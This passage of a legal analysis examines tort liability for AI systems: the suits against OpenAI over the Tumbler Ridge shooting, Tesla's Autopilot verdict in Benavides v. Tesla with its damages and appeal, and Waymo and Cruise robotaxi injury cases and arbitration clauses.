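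Human reviewers could clear most innocent users, but only by reading their private conversations. If companies reported users to the police, the police would sometimes send armed officers to the home of somebody who was ill or joking. People might also stop telling chatbots about violent thoughts, although therapists made a similar objection in *Tarasoff* and the court was not persuaded. If the duty depended on what a company knows, a company could avoid it by choosing not to review conversations.

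These objections are much weaker once the company's own staff have read a conversation and judged it dangerous. Seven suits over the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on February 10, 2026, allege something close to this. Families of people killed or injured filed them in the federal court in San Francisco in April. The families allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but did not report it, and that the shooter later opened a second account and continued the same conversations, according to Michigan Public (2026). OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police, and Altman apologised publicly shortly before the families sued, according to Edelson PC.

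More families sued in September. They allege that OpenAI's safety team recommended telling the authorities, and that public relations officials, including the chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, overruled it. OpenAI disputes this account, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). If the families can prove their account, OpenAI could not argue, as it does in Florida, that it had no way of knowing. A duty-to-warn claim could still fail under *Thompson* if the shooter never identified a victim or a school. A court might answer that requiring an identifiable victim makes much less sense when a company could have called the police than when the only useful step is to warn the victim.

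The families also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooting, which will be harder to prove than negligence. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack by failing to remove the Islamic State group from their platforms. That case concerned a federal statute, but the court drew on general tort principles and required conscious, culpable participation in the attack. ChatGPT is less passive than a website that hosts posts, because it replies to each user, but the families would still have to show that people at OpenAI knowingly helped the shooter. A decision not to call the police, even a negligent one, would not clearly meet that standard.

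## Tesla cases: liability when a human is still the driver

Tesla usually defends crash cases much as OpenAI defends *Raine*, by arguing that the user ignored the rules and caused the harm. The argument suits a carmaker better because the person in the driver's seat has a legal duty to watch the road. It helped Tesla win the first two jury trials over Autopilot.

### Tesla's early jury wins

Justine Hsu sued Tesla after her Model S swerved into a median on a city street with Autopilot on and the airbag injured her face. In April 2023 a Los Angeles jury awarded her nothing. Tesla had cited the warning in its manual against using Autopilot on city streets.

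That October, a jury in Riverside County, California, decided the first case about a death. Micah Lee's Model 3 had veered off a highway at 65 miles an hour, hit a palm tree and caught fire. Lee died, and his two passengers were severely injured. Lee had been drinking, and Tesla disputed that Autopilot was on. The jury cleared Tesla by a vote of 9–3, though Marquette University Law School writes that the jurors had no trouble reaching that verdict. They found that the car had no manufacturing defect, which is narrower than finding that Autopilot's design was safe.

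Unlike Hsu, who chose to use Autopilot where Tesla told her not to, Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were bystanders, standing beside a parked car when a Tesla hit it. Their case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, produced the first federal jury verdict over a fatal Autopilot crash, according to Insurance Journal.

### The Key Largo crash

Both sides agree on most of what happened on April 25, 2019. Beth Bloom, the federal judge in Florida who presided over the case, set out the facts in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

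George McGee had bought his Model S about three months earlier, partly to help with a 100-mile drive between Boca Raton and Key Largo. He was near home with Autopilot on, driving on Card Sound Road, which has two lanes and is mostly unlit. The car's cruise control would not go above 45 miles an hour there, so McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign. The Tesla went straight through and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the couple standing next to it. Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Angulo was seriously injured.

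McGee told the emergency operator, "Oh my God, I wasn't looking." He later accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, about 11 seconds' travel at his speed.

The car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not brake or sound an alarm. Tesla says the detection came from "shadow mode", software that collected data for future features and was not connected to the brakes. About a minute before the crash, the display had shown McGee a message that the cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it. The steering stayed on because he was pressing the pedal only lightly. Autopilot shut off 1.65 seconds before the impact and displayed a visual alert, which McGee could not see because he was looking at the floor.

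McGee also had a record of inattention, which Tesla's computers had logged. Autopilot sounded warnings when it did not detect his hands on the wheel, and if he ignored them it locked him out, which Tesla called a strikeout. He had 23 strikeouts in three months. The lockout ended as soon as he put the car in Park and back into Drive, so he often pulled over to do that and then carried on. He had already had one strikeout on the drive that ended in the crash, and one more warning chime would have triggered a second.

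Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs sued McGee, the driver, separately and settled with him. Tesla was therefore the only defendant at the trial, and it had an incentive to blame McGee.

### The claims that reached the jury

Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo brought four claims against Tesla. In June 2025, Judge Bloom dismissed two of them, for reasons that also matter to people suing over chatbots.

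The first claim alleged a manufacturing defect, but the plaintiffs had no evidence that McGee's copy of Autopilot differed from the one Tesla intended to make. They asked the judge to let the claim proceed because experts had not settled how to classify mistakes in AI software. She called that argument "specious". The other claim, for negligent misrepresentation, failed because neither victim had heard or relied on anything Tesla said. The plaintiffs argued that McGee's reliance should be enough, but Florida law requires the injured person to have relied on the statement.

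The claims for failure to warn and design defect went to trial. On warnings, Tesla argued that everybody knows it is dangerous to drive without looking. Bloom thought the question was instead whether it was obvious that a driver could not rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision. McGee had testified that he thought of it as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes.

McGee had never opened the manual, which would normally defeat a claim that its warnings were inadequate. The plaintiffs avoided this rule by arguing that Tesla had made the warnings hard to find by providing the manual only electronically. McGee did see messages on the display to keep his hands on the wheel, but they didn't mention that he might kill someone if he didn't. Bloom explained that this makes them instructions, not warnings, under Florida law. The same reasoning could cause problems for chatbot companies, because "AI can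 make mistakes" doesn't mention injury either.

### The three missing features

The plaintiffs' design claim was that Tesla should have built three things into the car.

The first was a limit on where Autopilot would switch on, often called geofencing. Tesla's manual ruled out roads like Card Sound Road, yet the car let McGee use Autopilot there. In 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, had recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Cadillac's Super Cruise already had such a limit.

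In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) replied that more than 70 models on sale in 2019 had driver assistance and only the Cadillac had geofencing. Cadillac's Super Cruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel, so Cadillac needed to control where they could use it. Tesla also said that Autopilot followed lane markings and was not built around maps. This last point is not very convincing, because the car lowered its maximum cruising speed on roads like this one and so could evidently distinguish them from highways.

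The second missing feature was a camera to check whether the driver was looking at the road. Tesla relied on sensing hands on the wheel, which it says was the normal method for a hands-on system, and only four cars used a camera. Tesla says the sensors detected McGee's hands continuously for the last 20 seconds, and offers this as proof that he was in control. But it also illustrates the plaintiffs' complaint, because the system classed him as attentive while his head was near the floor.

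The third was automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. Tesla's argument is much stronger here. In 2019 the industry designed automatic braking to avoid hitting the back of a vehicle ahead in the same lane, and NHTSA tested it on that basis. At the start of the trial, Tesla challenged the plaintiffs to name a car that would have stopped at that junction, and Tesla says they never tried. Braking for everything beside the road would also make cars stop suddenly for no reason and risk being hit from behind.

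One of the plaintiffs' experts, Alan Moore, suggested a simpler change, which was to lock a driver out of the steering feature for a week after three forced shutdowns. This may have been the plaintiffs' best idea, because it needed no new hardware and would have affected few careful drivers. A driver with 23 forced shutdowns in three months would probably not have had Autopilot that evening. The proposal also resembles the argument in *Raine* that OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of messages and let the conversation continue.

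Even so, it is uncertain whether any of these changes would have prevented the crash. Moore conceded that McGee could have reached for his phone and hit the Tahoe in a car without Autopilot, and that other drivers had run the same stop sign without it. The plaintiffs' other expert, Mary Cummings, called it "speculative" to say what McGee would have done. Bloom let the claim go ahead because the plaintiffs needed only evidence that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in the crash, and both experts testified that Autopilot had made McGee complacent.

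### Elon Musk's statements and the crash data

The plaintiffs also used Tesla's publicity. In a company video, Tesla said the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Parts of the video were staged, and one car crashed during filming. In September 2016, Musk said that a Tesla's radar would detect anything dense in its path, even "an alien spaceship", and that braking probably worked better with Autopilot on. Two days before the crash in Key Largo, he predicted that by the following year "having a human intervene will decrease safety".

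The 2016 remark is more damaging because it was about cars braking for obstacles and mostly described what they could already do. The later remark was a forecast, and Musk said at the same time that Autopilot would still have to check for hands on the wheel for at least six months.

There was no evidence that McGee had seen the video or heard these remarks, and he did not think Musk had influenced his purchase. Bloom held that this was irrelevant to whether the danger was obvious, which depends on what a reasonable person would have known. She also cited a survey Tesla had commissioned in Germany, in which 47 of 675 drivers thought Autopilot meant the car could drive itself. She called this a significant number, but it is only 7%, and a jury could as easily take it to show that most people understood the name.

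Tesla argues that Musk's comments were about future cars and made the trial about him. The judge gave this argument some support, calling the plaintiffs "misleading" and "manipulative" for taking statements out of context, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025).

The two sides also fought over the car's records. Tesla had said it did not have key data from the crash, but an expert for the plaintiffs later recovered the data from the car's computer. The plaintiffs accused the company of a cover-up and asked Bloom to penalise it. According to Tesla's motion, she rejected the claim that the company had withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith, and found that the plaintiffs' case had not suffered. She still let the jury hear how Tesla had handled the data, but later ruled that this was irrelevant to punitive damages. The $200 million is therefore not a sanction for hiding evidence,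 though the episode may have made jurors trust Tesla less.

### What the jury awarded

In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued Angulo's losses at $70 million and those of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million, or $129 million in all. Florida generally makes a defendant pay only for its own share of the fault, so Tesla owes 33% of the $129 million, or $42.57 million. The jury also imposed $200 million in punitive damages on Tesla alone, which brings Tesla's total to $242.57 million. News reports round this to $243 million.

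Most of the money is therefore punitive damages, which Tesla can challenge in several ways. Florida limits punitive damages in most cases to three times the compensatory damages. If "compensatory damages" means Tesla's share, the most it can owe in punitive damages is $127.71 million, on top of the $42.57 million in compensation. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution allows no more than one dollar of punitive damages for each dollar of compensation in a case like this, and that the jury should have valued the losses at no more than $69 million. The table shows what Tesla would pay under each outcome, before interest and legal costs.

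| Outcome | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $42.57m | $200m | $242.57m |
| Punitive damages limited to three times Tesla's share | $42.57m | $127.71m | $170.28m |
| Punitive damages equal to Tesla's share | $42.57m | $42.57m | $85.14m |
| No punitive damages | $42.57m | none | $42.57m |
| Losses valued at $69m, no punitive damages | $22.77m | none | $22.77m |

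Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, and says the decision "cost the company dearly". That is true so far, but Tesla would still pay less than the settlement offer if the appeals court removed all the punitive damages.

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. In February 2026 she refused, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

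### The appeal

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama (No. 26-10858). As of early December 2026, there was no sign that the court had heard argument or ruled.

Several business groups, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, filed a joint brief supporting Tesla in July (*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, 2026). The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 (2026) reported that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to reverse the verdict or at least apply the three-times limit. The plaintiffs gave most of their answers to Tesla's arguments before the trial, and Bloom accepted many of those answers.

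Under Florida law, juries must judge a design by the "state of the art" when the company made the product. Tesla says that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped with the driver's foot on the accelerator. The plaintiffs answer that a car could have been safer without stopping itself. If Autopilot had been unavailable on that road, or had detected that McGee was not looking, he might have been paying attention. The plaintiffs also have a good argument from the statute's wording, because "scientific and technical knowledge" concerns what engineers knew how to do. The Cadillac is evidence that they knew how to build geofencing, even if few companies had done so.

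Tesla argues that McGee was the sole cause of the crash, because he was speeding, had overridden the cruise control and admitted fault. The plaintiffs respond that an accident can have more than one legal cause, and that manufacturers must guard against carelessness they can foresee. McGee's carelessness was easy to foresee, because Tesla's software had recorded it 23 times. Under Florida law, a driver's misuse defeats the whole claim only if it was the only legal cause. Otherwise it reduces the company's share of the fault, and the jury has already assigned two-thirds to McGee. An appeals court will be reluctant to change that division, since it must view the evidence in the way most favourable to the verdict.

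Tesla argued in its post-trial motion that it should get a new trial if any one of the theories the jury considered lacked sufficient evidence. This argument could be more dangerous for the plaintiffs than the arguments about McGee. If the jurors blamed Tesla only for the lack of braking outside the lane, they chose the theory with the weakest evidence. A Texas court similarly ordered a new trial in *Ford v. Ledesma* because the jury might have relied on a theory that the plaintiff had not properly proved.

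One objection to holding Tesla liable is that liability will discourage safety features. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce points out that nobody says every car needs geofencing and cameras. The plaintiffs said the Model S needed them because it had Autopilot, so Tesla might have avoided liability by leaving Autopilot out. This concern is reasonable if driver assistance saves lives overall, but it doesn't address the plaintiffs' theory that Autopilot created a new danger by encouraging people to stop watching the road. It is fair to ask a carmaker to control a new risk that its feature creates, and geofencing would still have allowed Autopilot on the highways for which Tesla designed it.

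### Whether the punitive damages will survive

The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) criticizes the jury for punishing Tesla after finding the driver mainly responsible. Those decisions are consistent, because a company can act recklessly and still cause less of the harm than someone else. It is harder to determine whether Tesla's conduct was bad enough to justify punitive damages. Florida's standard for carmakers is a reckless disregard for human life "equivalent to manslaughter", and the plaintiffs had to prove their case for punitive damages by clear and convincing evidence.

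Bloom let the jury decide on punitive damages because the NTSB had warned Tesla about Autopilot's use on unsuitable roads, Tesla could have restricted that use, and a jury could conclude that the company put product development and profit first. Tesla relies on *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), in which a Florida appeals court refused to let another plaintiff seek punitive damages over Autopilot. That court described Autopilot as state of the art and said it met all industry and regulatory standards. Federal judges applying Florida law normally follow Florida's appeals courts unless they have good reason to think the state's supreme court would disagree.

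Bloom distinguished *Banner* because it came at an early stage and its record lacked evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have fixed it. Tesla says this evidence was largely undermined at trial. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the Florida Supreme Court held in June 2026 that trial judges may not weigh the evidence when a plaintiff asks to add a claim for punitive damages, and that the clear-and-convincing standard applies only at trial. *Banner* was decided at that early stage, so it may now carry less weight, which would help the plaintiffs. Tesla can still argue that a company that meets industry standards is not reckless, and the *Benavides* plaintiffs had to meet the clear-and-convincing standard.

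The three-times limit on punitive damages is probably Tesla's best chance of paying less. How to calculate it is a question of law, so the appeals court can decide it without reconsidering the jury's findings. According to the Chamber's brief, Bloom calculated the limit from the full $129 million, which gives $387 million and leaves the $200 million punitive award intact. The Chamber objects that under this method a company with 1% of the fault for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation but up to $3 million in punitive damages. It also cites *Coates v. R.J. Reynolds* (2023), in which the Florida Supreme Court compared a $16 million punitive award with the $150,000 left after the reduction for fault, rather than the original $300,000.

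The plaintiffs can reply that punitive damages punish conduct, and that Tesla's conduct was just as bad however much blame McGee deserved. That is a sensible view of the purpose of punishment, but it is hard to reconcile with *Coates*.

### Settlements, and the lack of a Full Self-Driving verdict

*Benavides* concerned Autopilot on a 2019 car, not Full Self-Driving (FSD), which McGee's car lacked the hardware to run. Headlines about Tesla's "self-driving" verdict obscure this difference, which would change the arguments in a case about FSD. Because FSD is also meant for city streets, a plaintiff could not easily argue that Tesla should have switched it off on an ordinary road. But an owner has much better reason to expect a car with FSD to stop at a junction.

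The best-known fatal crash involving FSD killed Johna Story, a 71-year-old pedestrian, on an Arizona interstate in November 2023. She had stopped to help after an earlier accident, and a Model Y hit her in sun glare. The crash contributed to a federal investigation of how FSD performs in poor visibility. Unlike in McGee's case, the central question at trial would have been why the software failed to respond to what was in front of it, but Tesla settled a suit over the death in June 2026, before a jury could consider that question. No jury appears to have decided a case about a death or injury involving FSD.

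Tesla has also settled Autopilot cases. A month after the *Benavides* verdict, it settled a suit over the death of Jovani Maldonado, a 15-year-old who was in his father's pickup when a Tesla hit it in California in 2019. In September 2026 it settled another over a crash into a fire truck. Tesla had already settled the Huang case in 2024, before it had lost any Autopilot trial, so the later settlements don't necessarily show that the verdict frightened the company. Because of the settlements, lawyers and insurers still have very few verdicts to help them value a claim.

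### The Texas house crash

Tesla's argument about drivers who override the system is much stronger for a 2026 crash in Texas, in which a Model 3 crashed into a home and killed a 76-year-old grandmother. In July the NTSB found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, which "overrode" Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

McGee had also overridden part of the system, but he pressed the accelerator lightly enough for the car to keep steering, so the plaintiffs could still argue that he trusted it to do the rest. A driver who pushes the accelerator to the floor is giving the car a direct command. If the driver did so deliberately, the case looks like ordinary negligence or worse. If the driver pressed the wrong pedal by mistake, the victim's family could argue that the car should have recognised the error, but they would need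 to show that a reasonable design could do so without blocking drivers who need to accelerate.

The NTSB's finding does not decide who has to pay. The agency investigates accidents to prevent new ones, and federal law bars its accident reports from evidence in suits for damages. The family and Tesla would have to prove what happened using the car's data and their own experts. The finding still shows why it is risky to assume from the first reports of a crash that the software was driving.

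### The marketing cases

People who bought Tesla's software but were not hurt have brought a different kind of claim. They say they paid for a car that would drive itself and did not get one. The California DMV's ruling against Tesla's product names gave them some support, although it did not award them anything.

Buyers who sued Tesla as a group faced a dispute over who had seen its advertising. A class action lets many people with the same claim sue together, which makes sense when each has lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer. Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class* reported that Tesla asked the Ninth Circuit to break up the classes, arguing that there was no proof every member had seen the disputed statement on its website. An appellate ruling in October 2026 went against the buyers' class. Losing the right to sue as a group leaves most owners with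 a claim worth a few thousand dollars and little practical way to pursue it, but it does not mean that the advertising was accurate.

Tesla's public statements have therefore helped the claims of two people who never relied on them more than the claims of many people who paid for the software. Buyers who sue over false advertising usually have to connect the statement to their own purchase. In *Benavides*, the plaintiffs could use Tesla's statements as evidence of what an ordinary driver would expect from Autopilot, even though McGee said Musk had not influenced him.

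## Waymo cases: liability when no human is driving

In *Benavides*, the jury put two-thirds of the responsibility on the driver, George McGee. A Waymo has no driver, so a person it injures will usually sue the company that put it on the road. By August 2026, Waymo was deploying driverless cars in 15 American cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). No jury appears to have decided an injury claim against Waymo, so lawyers have to predict its liability from two other companies' crashes, a few disputes and the general law of negligence.

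### Uber in Tempe and Cruise in San Francisco

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but it kept changing its classification of her and did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to intervene, but the NTSB found that she had been looking at her phone. The NTSB also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly.

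Herzberg's family settled with Uber within two weeks. Arizona prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Her presence would have simplified a civil claim against Uber, because the family could have held the company responsible for its employee's carelessness without proving that anything was wrong with the software.

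A robotaxi from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, injured a pedestrian in San Francisco on October 2, 2023, with no safety driver in the car. A human driver hit her first, knocking her into the robotaxi's path, and fled. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. Its system had not detected that she was underneath, so it moved again and dragged her more than 20 feet. Cruise settled with her for a reported $8 million to $12 million, according to Baller Alert's *Robotaxi Lawsuits*.

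Cruise could have argued that even a careful driver would not have avoided the first impact. It could not have said the same about the dragging, because a person who had just driven over somebody would know not to pull away.

Cruise's early reports to regulators left out the dragging. The company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty, and in a separate criminal case it admitted filing a false report and paid a $500,000 fine. None of that money went to the victim. The incomplete reports probably hurt Cruise more than the settlement did. California's DMV suspended its driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

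### Negligence without a software defect

When a robotaxi has no safety driver, a plaintiff cannot blame a careless employee at the wheel or sue the software itself. The plaintiff can still sue the company for negligence in two ways.

One approach is to blame decisions people at the company made. Cowan (2026), in *Get way more money on your Waymo cases*, advises other plaintiffs' lawyers to look for failures such as operating in unsafe conditions, ignoring earlier incidents or not supervising the remote staff who assist the cars. A company that sends its cars into a flooded street may be careless even if every car works as its engineers intended. Cowan recommends adding a product liability claim but considers it narrower and harder to prove. He also warns lawyers not to write in the complaint that the system worked fine, because that would be awkward if they later needed to prove a defect.

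The other way is to treat the car's driving as the company's driving. If a robotaxi runs a red light, the plaintiff can argue that the company operating it ran the light, without having to find the fault in the code. Oscar Nilsson, a motorcyclist, tried this after a collision with a Cruise test car in San Francisco in 2017. He sued General Motors for negligence alone, alleging that the car had driven carelessly. In its answer, General Motors accepted that the car had to be driven with reasonable care but denied any lack of care. The case settled in 2018, so no court ruled on his theory.

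When nobody is in the driver's seat, California's Vehicle Code defines the operator as whoever "causes the autonomous technology to engage". The legislature did not write that definition to settle who pays damages, and read literally it might describe a passenger who taps the button to start the ride. A court is very unlikely to read it that way, since the passenger has no control over how the car drives. But DK Law, a firm that represents injured people, is still a little too confident when it tells potential clients that Waymo is "legally the driver" in California.

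Treating the company as the driver would matter most in cases with small damages. Hiring an expert to examine driving software may cost more than a plaintiff could recover for a broken wrist, whereas showing a jury video of a car running a red light costs little. People suing over chatbots have no similar shortcut, because conversations aren't governed by anything like a traffic code.

### *Hanki v. Waymo*

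The best-documented injury suit against Waymo comes from Jenifer Hanki, who was cycling in a San Francisco bicycle lane on February 16, 2025. In *Complaint for Monetary and Punitive Damages*, her lawyers, Stephenson and Noosha (2025), allege that a Waymo had pulled over beside the lane, where signs prohibited stopping, to let out four passengers, and that one of them opened a rear door into her path. They say a second Waymo was crossing into the lane for its own drop-off, which left her no room to swerve, and that she hit the door and flew off her bicycle into the second car.

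Hanki is suing Waymo and Alphabet for negligence, strict product liability, battery and intentional infliction of emotional distress, and is seeking punitive damages. Nobody appears to have reported a formal answer from Waymo, a ruling or a settlement. In October 2026, Baller Alert still described her account as unproven.

Her negligence claim looks the most promising. She cites traffic laws on where vehicles may stop, blocking bicycle lanes and opening doors into traffic. Like the plaintiffs who accuse ChatGPT of practising medicine without a licence, she wants the court to presume negligence because a law was broken, but her injury is much closer than theirs to the kind of harm the relevant law was meant to prevent.

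Waymo's most obvious defence is that a passenger opened the door, and the rule about doors applies to the person who opens one. Hanki can answer that Waymo chose the stopping place and that a human taxi driver could have told the passenger to wait. Her product claim is based on Safe Exit, a feature Waymo advertises that is supposed to warn passengers about approaching cyclists. Hanki alleges that it gave no warning.

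She also alleges that the passengers left and that Waymo declined to identify them. Shifting part of the blame to a passenger could become uncomfortable for Waymo, because it would mean helping to identify its own customer. Waymo also cannot shift blame from one car's operator to the other's, because it operated both.

The battery claim is much weaker. Battery requires intent, and Hanki argues that Waymo had it because the company was substantially certain that its cars' doors would hit cyclists. Any large taxi company knows that some of its passengers will eventually open a door into a cyclist. The Restatement (Third) of Torts advises courts to limit intent based on substantial certainty to cases where the defendant knows that harm will come to a particular person or a small group in one area. Otherwise almost every large business would be committing intentional torts.

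### Passengers and the arbitration clause

A passenger injured in a robotaxi may never get a jury trial, because the app's terms can require arbitration, a private process in which the parties agree to accept an arbitrator's decision.

Gino Wilkins, a Cruise employee, was injured while riding in one of the company's cars as an ordinary customer. He sued Cruise and two General Motors companies for negligence, product liability and breach of warranty. In *Wilkins v. Cruise*, decided on July 14, 2026, the California Court of Appeal sent all his claims to arbitration. The sign-up screen had told users that by continuing they agreed to the terms. According to LCW's *California Court Enforces Online Arbitration Agreement Where App Gave Users Clear Notice* (2026), the court held that Cruise had not hidden the arbitration section, although it began on the twelfth of about 31 phone screens of terms.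 The court also let the General Motors companies enforce the clause, although they had not signed it.

*Wilkins* is about consent to a contract and does not affect who was at fault. An arbitrator can still award damages, but arbitrations are usually confidential and create no precedent. If most passengers go to arbitration, courts will have fewer chances to decide what care a robotaxi company owes its passengers.

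Waymo's terms contain a similar clause, and Cowan, who represents injured people, accepts that it binds account holders. He points out that a passenger hurt in an Uber can sometimes sue the driver in court while arbitrating against the company, but a Waymo passenger has no driver to sue.

Waymo (2023) also claims that its terms bind "a guest in a ride requested by another user". This claim is harder to defend because a guest may never have seen the terms. Cowan expects their enforceability against a guest to depend on facts such as whether the guest knew about them, had ridden before or was a child.

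Pedestrians and cyclists without a Waymo account have not agreed to its terms and can sue in court. It is less certain whether a pedestrian who has the app can do so, because Waymo could argue that the terms require her to go to arbitration. Disney made a comparable argument in 2024, after a widower sued over his wife's death following a restaurant meal. It cited the terms of his streaming subscription to try to move the suit to arbitration, but dropped the argument after public criticism.

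California requires anyone who carries passengers for payment to use the "utmost care", a higher standard than ordinary negligence. The law firm Steven M. Sweat Personal Injury Lawyers suggests that this rule may cover robotaxis. The argument is good because the state's supreme court held in *Gomez v. Superior Court* (2005) that the rule could cover a ride at Disneyland. A Waymo passenger may therefore have a stronger claim than a pedestrian, but may have to make it in private.

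Passengers can also be partly at fault. In November 2025, a Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona, stopped on a teenage passenger's foot and stayed there until emergency workers lifted the car. Waymo said he had opened the door at 35 mph and tried to get out before the car stopped. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that a police officer heard him say the car had told him to get out in the middle of the street. If the case led to a claim, the car's recordings would probably show which account was right.

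Daniel Linley, a tennis instructor, sued in small-claims court, alleging that the trunk of his Waymo would not open and that the car drove away with about $1,000 of his equipment while he was on the phone to the company. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo drove off with SF tennis instructor's equipment in trunk, suit alleges* reported the filing, but the outcome does not appear to be public.

### Crashes that involve a Waymo but may not be its fault

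Waymo has to report certain crashes to NHTSA whether or not its car caused them. In June 2026 one of its cars was waiting at a red light in Scottsdale when a speeding SUV crossed two lanes and hit it from behind. The SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries, so the crash appears in federal records as a serious one involving a Waymo, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. In Atlanta that October, a car travelling at high speed hit an SUV, crossed into a Waymo's lane and struck the Waymo, which had already stopped, according to The Machine Record.

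Waymo wrote both of those accounts and has an interest in how they read. It is also the main source for a July 2026 crash in Los Angeles that critically injured a woman. The company said that another car had hit a pedestrian and then swerved into its robotaxi, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). The robotaxi's cameras should make such accounts easier to check than a human driver's memory, if the other side can get the video.

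Authorities cannot always determine fault, even when a crash looks simple. In May 2024 a car hit a Waymo from behind on a Los Angeles freeway. Waymo said the other driver was doing about 86 mph in a 65 mph zone, but the authorities could not say which vehicle was at fault, according to The Machine Record's *A speeding car struck a Waymo vehicle in autonomous mode from behind*.

Reyes Law's *Has Waymo Caused a Fatal Crash* reports that Waymos had been involved in three fatal crashes by the end of August 2026, and that nobody had proved a Waymo caused any of them. The firm adds that NHTSA's crash counts do not assign fault or include the miles each company drove. A company may therefore have a higher count simply because it has more cars.

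But a driver can share the fault for a rear-end crash even if their car was stationary, for example if they had stopped suddenly on a fast road for no reason. Hanki's complaint is largely about where the first Waymo in her case had parked.

### The Santa Monica collision

On January 23, 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. Any damages claim would be small, and no suit appears to have followed. The crash is still the best available example for examining how careful a computer driver has to be, because the car reacted quickly but may have been going too fast.

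NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video. The Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left into 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth vehicle and crossed quickly in front of that vehicle, behind a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph when it braked and hit her.

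Waymo says the car slowed to under 6 mph before the impact. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026) reported that, according to Waymo's computer model, a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB's account does not give an impact speed.

If Waymo's figures are right, the car had about 18% of the energy at 6 mph that it would have had at 14 mph, because a moving car's energy is proportional to the square of its speed. The Waymo did much better than a careful human on reaction time alone.

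The comparison assumes that the human was also doing 17 mph when the girl appeared. A plaintiff's lawyer would ask whether a careful driver would have been going that fast. By a rough calculation from Waymo's own numbers, a Waymo travelling at 15 mph would have stopped before reaching her if it had braked equally hard from the same spot. Braking with a given force over a given distance removes a fixed amount of kinetic energy, which is proportional to the square of the speed. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 reduces the squared speed by 17² − 6², or 253, and a car travelling at 15 mph starts with only 225. The modelled human's squared speed falls by only 17² − 14², or 93, because a person starts braking later.

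| Driver and starting speed | Impact speed | Energy compared with a 14 mph impact |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive human at 17 mph (Waymo's model) | 14 mph | 100% |
| Attentive human at 15 mph | about 11.5 mph | 67% |
| Waymo at 17 mph (Waymo's figure) | under 6 mph | under 18% |
| Attentive human at 11 mph | about 5 mph | 14% |
| Waymo at 15 mph | no impact | none |

The rows for 11 and 15 mph are simple estimates. They slightly overstate the human's impact speeds, because a slower driver also travels less distance before braking. They also assume the girl would have been in the same place, although a different approach speed would have changed the timing. Even so, a human driving past the queue at 11 mph would have hit her no harder than the Waymo did, despite slower reactions.

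Waymo's best argument is that the car was going 17 mph where the limit was 25 mph. But it had left a 15 mph school zone about 40 feet earlier, or 1.6 seconds at that speed. Newton (2026), in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, thinks the car was probably speeding moments before the crash. That is plausible, but the NTSB has not published the car's speed inside the zone, and the car may still have been accelerating after a recent turn. Newton also writes that the NTSB found no evidence of speeding, but the agency's account contains no such finding, and all aspects of the crash remained under investigation.

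Obeying the speed limit would not settle liability anyway, because California also forbids driving faster than is reasonable for the conditions. It was drop-off time outside a school, the car had just let someone out, and a line of vehicles was blocking the view of the pavement. A careful driver might well expect a child to come out from between them.

KQED quotes Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, who notes that Waymos follow the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that a faster car would have hit the girl much harder. That is a fair comparison with how people actually drive. The standard in negligence law, however, is what a reasonable driver would do, and many drivers near schools don't meet it.

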